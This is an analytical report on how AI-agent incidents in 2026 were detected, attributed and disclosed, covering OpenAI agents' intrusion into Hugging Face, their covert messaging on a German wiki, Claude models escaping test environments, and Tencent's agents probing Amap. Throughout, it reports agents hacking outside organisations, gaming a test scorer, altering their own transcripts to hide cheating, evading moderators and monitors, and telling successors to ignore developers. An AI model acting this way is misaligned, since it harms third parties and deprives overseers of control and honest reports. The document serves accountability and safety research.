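Critics also suspect security firms of sparing their own governments. Companies blamed China, Russia or Iran in 88% of the cases where they attributed an attack on civil society to a state. The independent centres also found campaigns by Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Mexico, all friendly with Washington, which the company reports did not mention. This is good evidence that companies overlook some governments, but not proof that they protect them. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that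 China, Russia and Iran may really be the main offenders, and that the independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society cases.

Their figures are weak evidence on whether American firms protect their own government, because the independent centres did not attribute any of these campaigns to the United States either. Stuxnet is a partial counterexample, since Symantec, an American company, published a detailed analysis of what was reportedly an American weapon. But a Belarusian firm had already discovered it, so Symantec's silence would not have kept it secret. When firms in rival countries examine the same software, no single government can rely on all of them to stay quiet.

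### AI developers as detectors

When hackers use a commercial AI model, its developer may have records of their work that no victim has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which spies, criminals and others misused the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware and, if so, rewrite it until the products no longer did. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers.

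Victims usually see an attack only once it reaches their networks. Anthropic could also see the tools the hackers were building and targets that appeared only in their plans. It based its attribution on one operator's use of Russian, the choice of targets and the methods. It said this was consistent with public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, the group blamed for SolarWinds.

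Outsiders cannot easily check this attribution. Anthropic published the names of the malware and technical indicators that other defenders can look for, but the conversations with Claude remain in its own records. The attribution matches earlier public reports, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems if Anthropic's analysts used those reports to interpret what they saw. Microsoft's separate description of the hotel Wi-Fi technique, published in July 2026, supports Anthropic's account of the method more than its identification of the hackers.

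AI also makes it harder to infer state involvement from an operation's sophistication, as investigators used to do. Anthropic found lone individuals running campaigns that would recently have needed a skilled team. Account records can also mislead investigators. For about three weeks, one criminal used an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the activity would at first have appeared to be the victim's own.

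Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Maschmeyer and colleagues found that security firms also select for novelty, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how much misuse there is. An AI developer also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misuse, and Anthropic stopped all the cases in the report.

These records can expose a government only if its hackers use a company's model through the company's own service. If they download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer receives no record of what they do. And if the developer's own AI agent causes the damage, as at Hugging Face, the developer has the best evidence and a reason to hide it.

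## The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026: a victim detects another company's AI agents

OpenAI had more evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion than anyone else, but it did not realise that its own AI agents were responsible until 20 July 2026, a week after the intrusion ended. By then Hugging Face had detected the agents, expelled them from its servers and announced the break-in. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI cannot have concealed its role before 20 July, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible, but it had known about earlier misbehaviour by its agents.

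| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal server |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, entering its main systems on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
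| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI concerns its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish reports |

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face wrote that its sorting software flagged the intrusion because several signals fitted together. No single record was enough to reveal the agents. For example, logins from unfamiliar addresses are common on a large website, and so are programs that read unusual files, but an account that does both within a few minutes should be investigated.

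The agents entered the company's main systems on a Saturday, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face announced on Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week", so they probably went undetected for most of the weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that they did not reliably do so before.

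While expelling the agents, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical account of how investigators matched these logs against the company's records. The investigators grouped the actions they recovered into about 6,280 clusters. Having both sets of records helped because an intruder can alter its own logs, and these agents tampered with records of their actions inside OpenAI.

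Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). These models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator who pasted in attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A victim without that option would have taken much longer to reconstruct the attack.

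### An AI agent, but whose?

Hugging Face could tell from the intruder's behavior that it was dealing with AI. Many thousands of actions came from a swarm of temporary virtual computers, and the software behind them looked like a framework for AI security research. This evidence did not identify the model or its operator. The company thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used a downloaded one that had none. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published before OpenAI's admission, reported only that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack.

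The records did contain better clues. OpenAI's technical report says that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an account at another company where the agents had been storing files. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the server name by 16 July. Even if it had, the name would not have proved that OpenAI was responsible, because an intruder could have been working through a hijacked OpenAI machine. The agents themselves had worked through a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face later amended its report to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised.

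The agents' choice of files was also odd for a criminal. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and contents suggested they were related to tests of AI hacking ability. This might have led an investigator to suspect an AI developer, but many companies and universities use such tests.

Hugging Face looked at the datasets involved and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that investigated for OpenAI, reached a different conclusion using about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so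 that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hugging Face's logs were therefore poor evidence of the agents' motives, although they were good evidence of what the agents did.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity on an internal server. By then the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

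Investigators then searched files that the agents had stored with another company and found credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI's report says only that the match raised the possibility that both companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account in Hugging Face's records strengthened the evidence for a connection.

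OpenAI's security team discovered the agents' activity inside OpenAI six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, and needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two. OpenAI's first public statement gave a different impression. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw them leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet without permission. Staff who investigated the June alert traced it to the same kind of hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a server failed, other staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the server offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the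 significance of the agents' notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the intrusion a "warning shot", and the company concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The report also claims that OpenAI's current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting it in retrospect is an easy test. Outsiders have less evidence about the earlier warnings, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI.

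### Would OpenAI have disclosed it anyway?

OpenAI would probably have found out about the intrusion even if Hugging Face had not announced it publicly. OpenAI's own software raised the alert of 19 July, and nothing suggests that the announcement prompted it. The search of the stored files would still have turned up the credentials, and OpenAI would have had a reason to call.

We can only guess whether OpenAI would then have told the public. In its favour, it made its announcement about a day after establishing the connection. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier the same week OpenAI had published an account of other occasions when the same unreleased model escaped its test environment. But both disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement. By 21 July Hugging Face knew whose agents they were and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept the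 secret on its own.

OpenAI's conduct before 16 July is only slightly more informative. On 6 July it told a software maker about a flaw that its agents had exploited, which is normal in security, but it did not tell the public that agents had been reaching the internet since May. This may have been concealment by some employees, but if nobody with authority understood what was happening, it was closer to negligence. An employee who did understand could have considered reporting it outside the company, with whatever protection whistleblower law offered.

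OpenAI released further details under pressure over the next five weeks. By 24 July AI executives were publicly demanding more information, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). It published seven bullet points on 28 July, while Hugging Face's account ran to 23 pages. On 5 August OpenAI staff revealed the months of note-passing at Black Hat, a security conference. Later that month 15 state attorneys general asked for more information, and CyberScoop reported that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena two days before the full report appeared. The legal pressure may have affected the report's timing or contents, but OpenAI had already promised a report when the attorneys general wrote.

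The report still leaves out the instructions that researchers gave the agents, and identifies one of the other companies involved only as "Organization 1". *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what the agents did.

### Did the law require a report?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. One category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the only category that could apply is the one for models that deceive their developers, which doesn't require injury.

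Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by breaking their restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide this. The test was probably not designed to provoke deception, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill on set problems and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the financial damage was limited and a catastrophe was still a long way off.

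The August reports strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive. METR and Redwood found that agents had altered transcripts of their own actions to hide what a scorer might treat as cheating, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. It remains doubtful that the incident increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a warning shot, which suggests that the risk was greater than people had thought, but a court might want a clearer explanation of how stolen test data could lead to mass casualties.

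It is strange for a reporting law to make a developer decide whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk of catastrophe has risen, before it knows whether it must report. A report should help the government answer those questions. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected or alarming behaviour before anyone is harmed, including behaviour by unreleased models, and give officials the power to ask follow-up questions. They also point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most receive the most scrutiny. A developer that expects this scrutiny has a reason to disclose less.

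The European Union's AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Article 55 obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but the duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, played a smaller part, so a regulator might argue that the duty applied to that model. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test was not the one it sold, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident requires specific kinds of harm.

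### Victims who noticed nothing

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began reviewing the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in cases going back to April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

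The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Claude had got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords, so these victims were probably less well protected than Hugging Face and less likely to be watching their logs. In another case, Claude uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 systems ran it. The library's security software removed it after about an hour, but there is no sign that anyone traced it to Anthropic.

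Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and raised its count of cases to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

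Such accidents also happen outside hacking tests. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip saying that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

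The police therefore had a record of the incident but no reason to examine it. They had received a single false tip, on a site where people presumably leave false tips too, while Hugging Face's software had thousands of related actions to connect. Marking the tip as spam limited the harm but also made it less likely that anyone would ask who had sent it. The volunteers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could at least inspect public pages.

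Anthropic published the Philadelphia case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had worked round restrictions on real websites. It said it had notified each American government agency involved and briefed the White House on those cases, but it did not publicly name another government site to which Claude had submitted forms. In September, OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models. Compared with OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that a company will sometimes report accidents its victims have missed. But Anthropic began looking only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the Hugging Face intrusion public, and nobody outside the company can check what else its transcripts contain.

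## The German wiki, 2026: volunteers find OpenAI agents on the open web

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left their traces on private servers, where few outsiders could read them. Another group of OpenAI's agents wrote messages on public web pages in May and June 2026. No outsider is known to have recognised the messages for what they were until late August, when Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd went looking for stray AI agents. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Byrd, a former trader, was working for it under contract. They published their findings with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on the website collusion.wiki. OpenAI, which had probably known about the agents since June, confirmed the next day that they were its own.

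### Guessing where an agent could write

The Hugging Face attack prompted the search. The researchers tried several methods, and the one that worked started from a guess that a developer would probably stop an agent from posting to the web, even if it needed to read the web to answer research questions. Such an agent could leave a message only on a site whose software fails to separate reading from writing properly, as some very old web software does.

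Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes the researchers' account of what they did next. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software had this weakness. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, it listed UseModWiki, a program more than 20 years old, second among the wikis. The researchers then looked for signs of agents on sites of this kind.

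Most of what the researchers found was on DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers. It was 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so thousands of new ones stood out. The wiki's moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but its software saved every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild nearly all of the deleted pages from the edit history.

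The moderator was the first outsider to notice the posts, finding them on 2 June, almost three months before Von Arx and Byrd did, and removing them as spam. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed in the same way.

*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the failure of monitoring systems with the success of two people searching the internet. But something must have led OpenAI's staff to the wiki in June, and the company has not explained what. The contrast does hold among outsiders, since Bollinger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case of an uncontrolled AI system in June, when DseWiki was already full of agents' messages.

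### What the messages contained

The agents were answering timed sets of questions, usually five to a set, about public statistics such as the wages of cashiers. In one example they had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes before the others, which they had to answer much faster. They did not know what the later questions would be, but an agent that had already seen them could post the answers for other agents.

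The agents also shared ways to get around posting limits and hide their activity. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ", which would be among the last deleted. Other agents impersonated the moderators.

Published totals for these messages differ. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts there and 18,000 in all, with the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Texteditors.org. The figures are compatible because Reuters gave only a minimum, and only for the German wiki. About 13,000 of the edits came in the week starting 16 June.

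The agents used about 3,700 names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents may be different, because one agent could post under several names and several agents could share one.

### How the researchers identified OpenAI

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a connection with OpenAI. This was weak evidence by itself, because anyone can type a company's name into an old wiki, and a language model can be mistaken about who made it. But a hoax seems unlikely, because it would have required writing thousands of detailed messages about cashiers' wages on a site that nobody visited.

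The wiki's public logs showed that about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure has many other customers, so the addresses were only weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Some agents also connected through other cloud companies and Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

The tasks were better evidence of what kind of organisation was responsible. They had strict time limits, numbered rounds and obscure questions with checkable answers, all typical of the exercises AI companies use to train and test models. But several companies set such exercises, and the researchers could not tell whether this one was for training or testing.

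The most persuasive evidence that the agents were OpenAI's came from the company's visits to the wiki. DseWiki publicly logs its readers' addresses, and addresses connected with OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses appeared in the log. If employees were only looking at someone else's agents that were using their company's name, the operator of those agents would have had to stop them, by coincidence, a day after OpenAI's first visit.

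After the halt, there was a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic. Perhaps OpenAI had stopped one exercise without closing the route that the agents used, or perhaps the first exercise had ended. The researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the web, not their reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records.

The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was therefore strong before the company said anything, though mostly circumstantial. It was better than Mandiant's evidence against Unit 61398 in one respect, because OpenAI had been seen reacting to the activity.

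| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | First successful post on DseWiki |
| 2 June | The moderator notices the posts and begins deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity rises sharply |
| 21 June | OpenAI-related addresses first visit |
| 22 June | The agents stop, apart from a brief return on 1–2 July |
| Late August | Von Arx and Byrd find the messages |
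| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face does not mention the wiki |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to questions from members of Congress |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a reporting framework and six further incidents |

The acknowledgment gap was one day, but 75 days had already passed between the first visit from an OpenAI address and the researchers' report.

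### Did OpenAI conceal it?

Two anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The wiki's logs are separate evidence that people at OpenAI knew, and they put the date in June, earlier than "weeks" suggests. Employees may have looked at the wiki in June without telling senior officials until later. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

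According to four people, some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. A spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison called this a specific and quite narrow denial. The denial covers only the legal team, and only the investigation, not the decision to say nothing in public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, makes the stronger claim that executives pressured employees to keep quiet. Seetharaman and Satter's article of 4 September describes only the resistance to a wider inquiry.

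In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this was a cover-up, partly because OpenAI left the wiki out of its 26 August technical report. A company spokesperson gave a reasonable explanation for the omission, saying that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and did not belong in a report about it. The researchers also think the two incidents involved different groups of agents.

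The reply to Congress is harder to defend. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Mowshowitz writes that its reply of 31 August did not disclose the wiki incident, although question 13 rather clearly asked about such cases. The first visit from an OpenAI address had come ten weeks earlier. The company could argue that using a wiki to cheat on a test was not similar to breaking into another company's servers, but it could have described the case and let the representatives decide.

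OpenAI did tell one government body, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before 4 September, European officials knew about the incident while the American public and Congress did not. If OpenAI sent it afterwards, the exposure may have prompted the report. Nolan reports that the EU's rules give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst ones. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

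OpenAI explained that it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already published. It said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, mainly as a subject for research papers, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting such cases. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the explanation in full.

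The lack of a common standard may explain why nobody at OpenAI had the job of announcing the incident, but not why the company didn't contact the people affected. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. Several days earlier, the company had said in its statement that it was still notifying parties its models had affected.

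The evidence had been public since May, but no outsider had recognised it. Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up something that was on dozens of public websites. However, someone at OpenAI who looked at DseWiki in June would have seen an almost abandoned site whose moderator was already deleting the messages, and might reasonably have expected that nobody else would look.

OpenAI knew about the incident and did not disclose it, so it counts as concealed in the sense used here. It is less certain that senior people agreed to hide it. The anonymous accounts suggest that they did, but if staff had regarded the messages as one more research example, the company might have behaved in much the same way until Congress asked.

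Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident, but this is speculative. OpenAI already had the information that disclosure would have made public, and on 27 June its staff let a hacking test continue despite an alert. Public criticism might have made them more cautious, but the attack began less than three weeks after they first visited the wiki.

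### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published a procedure for reporting others, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who want to publish a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

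In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Several of the cases would have been almost impossible for outsiders to detect, so disclosing them is better evidence of openness than the confirmation of 5 September, which came after the researchers had published the messages.

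OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, 11 months before. Both can be right if OpenAI's staff noticed some cases long after they happened. If so, the public could hear of an incident long after it happened, even with a deadline of six or 12 days.

The framework might not have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki quickly. OpenAI says the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, and the agents had written on other people's websites. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication. OpenAI may issue a notice before an investigation ends, but it has not committed to doing so. The company also chooses the track, and the whole procedure is voluntary.

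### Swarmchasers and the search for more sites

The researchers published their data with their report, so other people could use the German messages as samples. Within a few hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, had given the data to his AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he was soon sharing sites the original report had not mentioned. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that formed on the chat service Discord. By 10 September the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

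Reuters compared the findings of six investigators or groups. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* describes three ways the investigators recognised the agents. Some searched for text identical to strings on DseWiki and posted at about the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A long identical string is good evidence because two unrelated people are very unlikely to type it. A shared question is weaker evidence, since a student in Iowa might ask it too.

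The investigators' totals ranged from about 10 new sites to 23, and Reuters could not verify each one. All the totals exceeded the number of sites OpenAI had named. Its statement said the agents "wrote to several internet sites", but Axios noted that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. Most of the new finds were small, sometimes a handful of posts, and volunteers could not trace most of them to any company. As with ProMED and HealthMap, agreement between the groups was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they could all start from the same German data.

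Once the messages were public, anyone could fake an agent's post in the same style, but edits that a site had dated before 4 September were harder to fake.

Volunteers could make a stronger case when they had IP addresses as well as text. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, examined about 16,500 automated requests for data from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, made between April and June. On 6 June, 40 minutes after one batch of requests, a user created a page on another affected wiki listing the exact URLs requested. Of the 54 Azure IP addresses behind that page and related activity, 45 had also been used to edit DseWiki. Cloud companies reassign IP addresses between customers, but reassignment would not easily explain so large an overlap. Rowan H-J called OpenAI's responsibility "highly likely".

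In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that agents had been using a public web security service since at least 6 March, and possibly since November 2025. They graded their evidence by confidence and linked only some of the activity to OpenAI. They also found that agents had tried to hack three providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 20 and 21 June.

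DseWiki's records contained a clue to the Australian case, a more serious incident than the one on the wiki. On 21 June an agent posted a page there asking others for the institute's prescription data and for technical details on requesting it. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the page, which had been in the researchers' published copy. In late September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health portal in June and that the government had learned of it only in September (CPO Magazine).

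Website owners also began to check their own logs. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the foundation discovered this itself rather than hearing about it from OpenAI.

Majid and colleagues spent 48 hours on the Australian case using only public data. They confirmed that agents had got into test versions of websites, but records of some of the agents' methods had been erased or were out of reach, so they could not rule out that the agents had seen sensitive data. An investigator would need the institute's server logs or OpenAI's records to settle this. Similar private network and cloud records also exposed Tencent's agents in October.

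## Tencent's agents, October 2026: network and cloud records as detectors

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents that the Chinese company Tencent was testing tried thousands of times to get visitor statistics from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Volunteers from several countries noticed within a week because the agents had sent their requests through web services whose records outsiders could read.

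### How the volunteers traced the agents

Swarmchasers, the group that formed after the discovery on the German wiki, published its full account on 14 October. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working on harmless tasks, such as finding out which entrance most people choose when they use Amap to navigate to a zoo. Amap shows this on its public pages but blocks automated visitors, so the agents used urlquery.net, a service that checks suspicious links by opening each one in its own browser and publishes a report. The agents put small programs into links, and urlquery's browser ran the programs and opened Amap for them.

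Each attempt left a public record. In early October some of the volunteers were at a hackathon on tools for tracking stray agents, where they ranked sites by how often urlquery had scanned them. Amap had suddenly moved to the top, according to 钛媒体's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026). If the agents had visited Amap directly, probably only Alibaba and Tencent would have had the records. Going through urlquery also made the agents harder for Alibaba to identify, since it would have seen urlquery's browser in its logs rather than a Tencent server.

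Published totals vary because they count different things. 每经网's *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (2026) reports 2,599 scans and at least 35,300 requests to Amap by 5 October, or about 14 requests per scan. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) gives 2,818 attempts for the whole period. These totals may make the operation seem larger than it was, since no more than 14 agents were working at once, according to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026).

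To find the operator, the volunteers looked at the temporary web inboxes where the agents collected their results. Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong had created all 17 of the inboxes the volunteers could inspect. This was weak evidence by itself, like the Azure addresses on the German wiki.

A label in the agents' traffic was more specific evidence. Requests that their code sent directly, instead of through urlquery, passed through a relay server that labelled them "hysandbox-ats". On 18 August, Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses ending in "hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com". An ordinary cloud customer should not be able to get a certificate for Tencent's own domain, so the label suggested that Tencent ran the system itself. Tencent also uses the prefix "HY" for Hunyuan, its family of AI models.

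FintecDaily still cautioned that this did not prove Tencent was operating the agents. Better evidence came from a person close to the company, who told the volunteers that a Tencent evaluation team had been testing how well other companies' models browse the web and answer questions. Tencent had not formally answered the group's questions when the report appeared, according to 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026).

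### Agents that read about themselves

The group had posted a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running. Two days later the volunteers found a comment in one of the agents' inboxes that used the word "fleet", the volunteers' own name for the agents. They weren't certain who had written it, but suspected that the agents had found the report. They then added text to the web page that was hidden from human readers but that software would read. It offered a free service for obtaining Amap data, and about ten requests arrived.

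Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time outsiders had communicated with a group of stray agents while it was running. The replies were poor evidence of who was responsible. One agent wrote that it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox, which matched the label, but it might have picked this up from the report. Several called themselves Claude, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken.

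The conversation also affected the agents the volunteers were studying. Any agent still running after 4 October might have read the report, and the group gave at least one of them the map data it was looking for. The earlier scans are therefore better evidence of how the agents behaved when nobody was talking to them.

### What Tencent admitted and disputed

On 16 October Tencent said on X that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, described this as apparently the first acknowledgment of rogue agents by a major Chinese company. The statement came two days after the full report and 12 days after the preliminary one.

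Tencent denied that its Hunyuan models were the source, and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The volunteers had not found coordination either, so they wrote of a "fleet" and not a "swarm". It is less clear which models were involved. The volunteers found the sandbox consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure, and FintecDaily reports that they thought the agents' code looked more like code written by Hunyuan or GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, than by Claude. But a test system can run any company's models, and coding style is weak evidence. Tencent has not published the test records that would show which models it used.

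Chinese reports also differ about Tencent Cloud's part. *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* (韦, 2026) reports that Tencent attributed the activity to evaluations of third-party models "rather than Tencent Cloud", while *腾讯云声明* (凤凰网科技, 2026) attributes the statement to Tencent Cloud. Tencent may have meant that its cloud business was not responsible for the tests, which fits the evidence. It may instead have meant that the agents were not running on its cloud servers, but the 17 inboxes suggest that they were.

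Of 426 programs that the volunteers analysed, about 190 referred to Alibaba's software for blocking bots. Other agents used access keys that a company had accidentally left in public code, and one set of these keys returned real data. Some tried to reach Alibaba servers meant only for development and testing. An unnamed source was therefore too generous in telling 每经网 that the agents had done nothing abnormal and had only looked for every possible way to finish their tasks.

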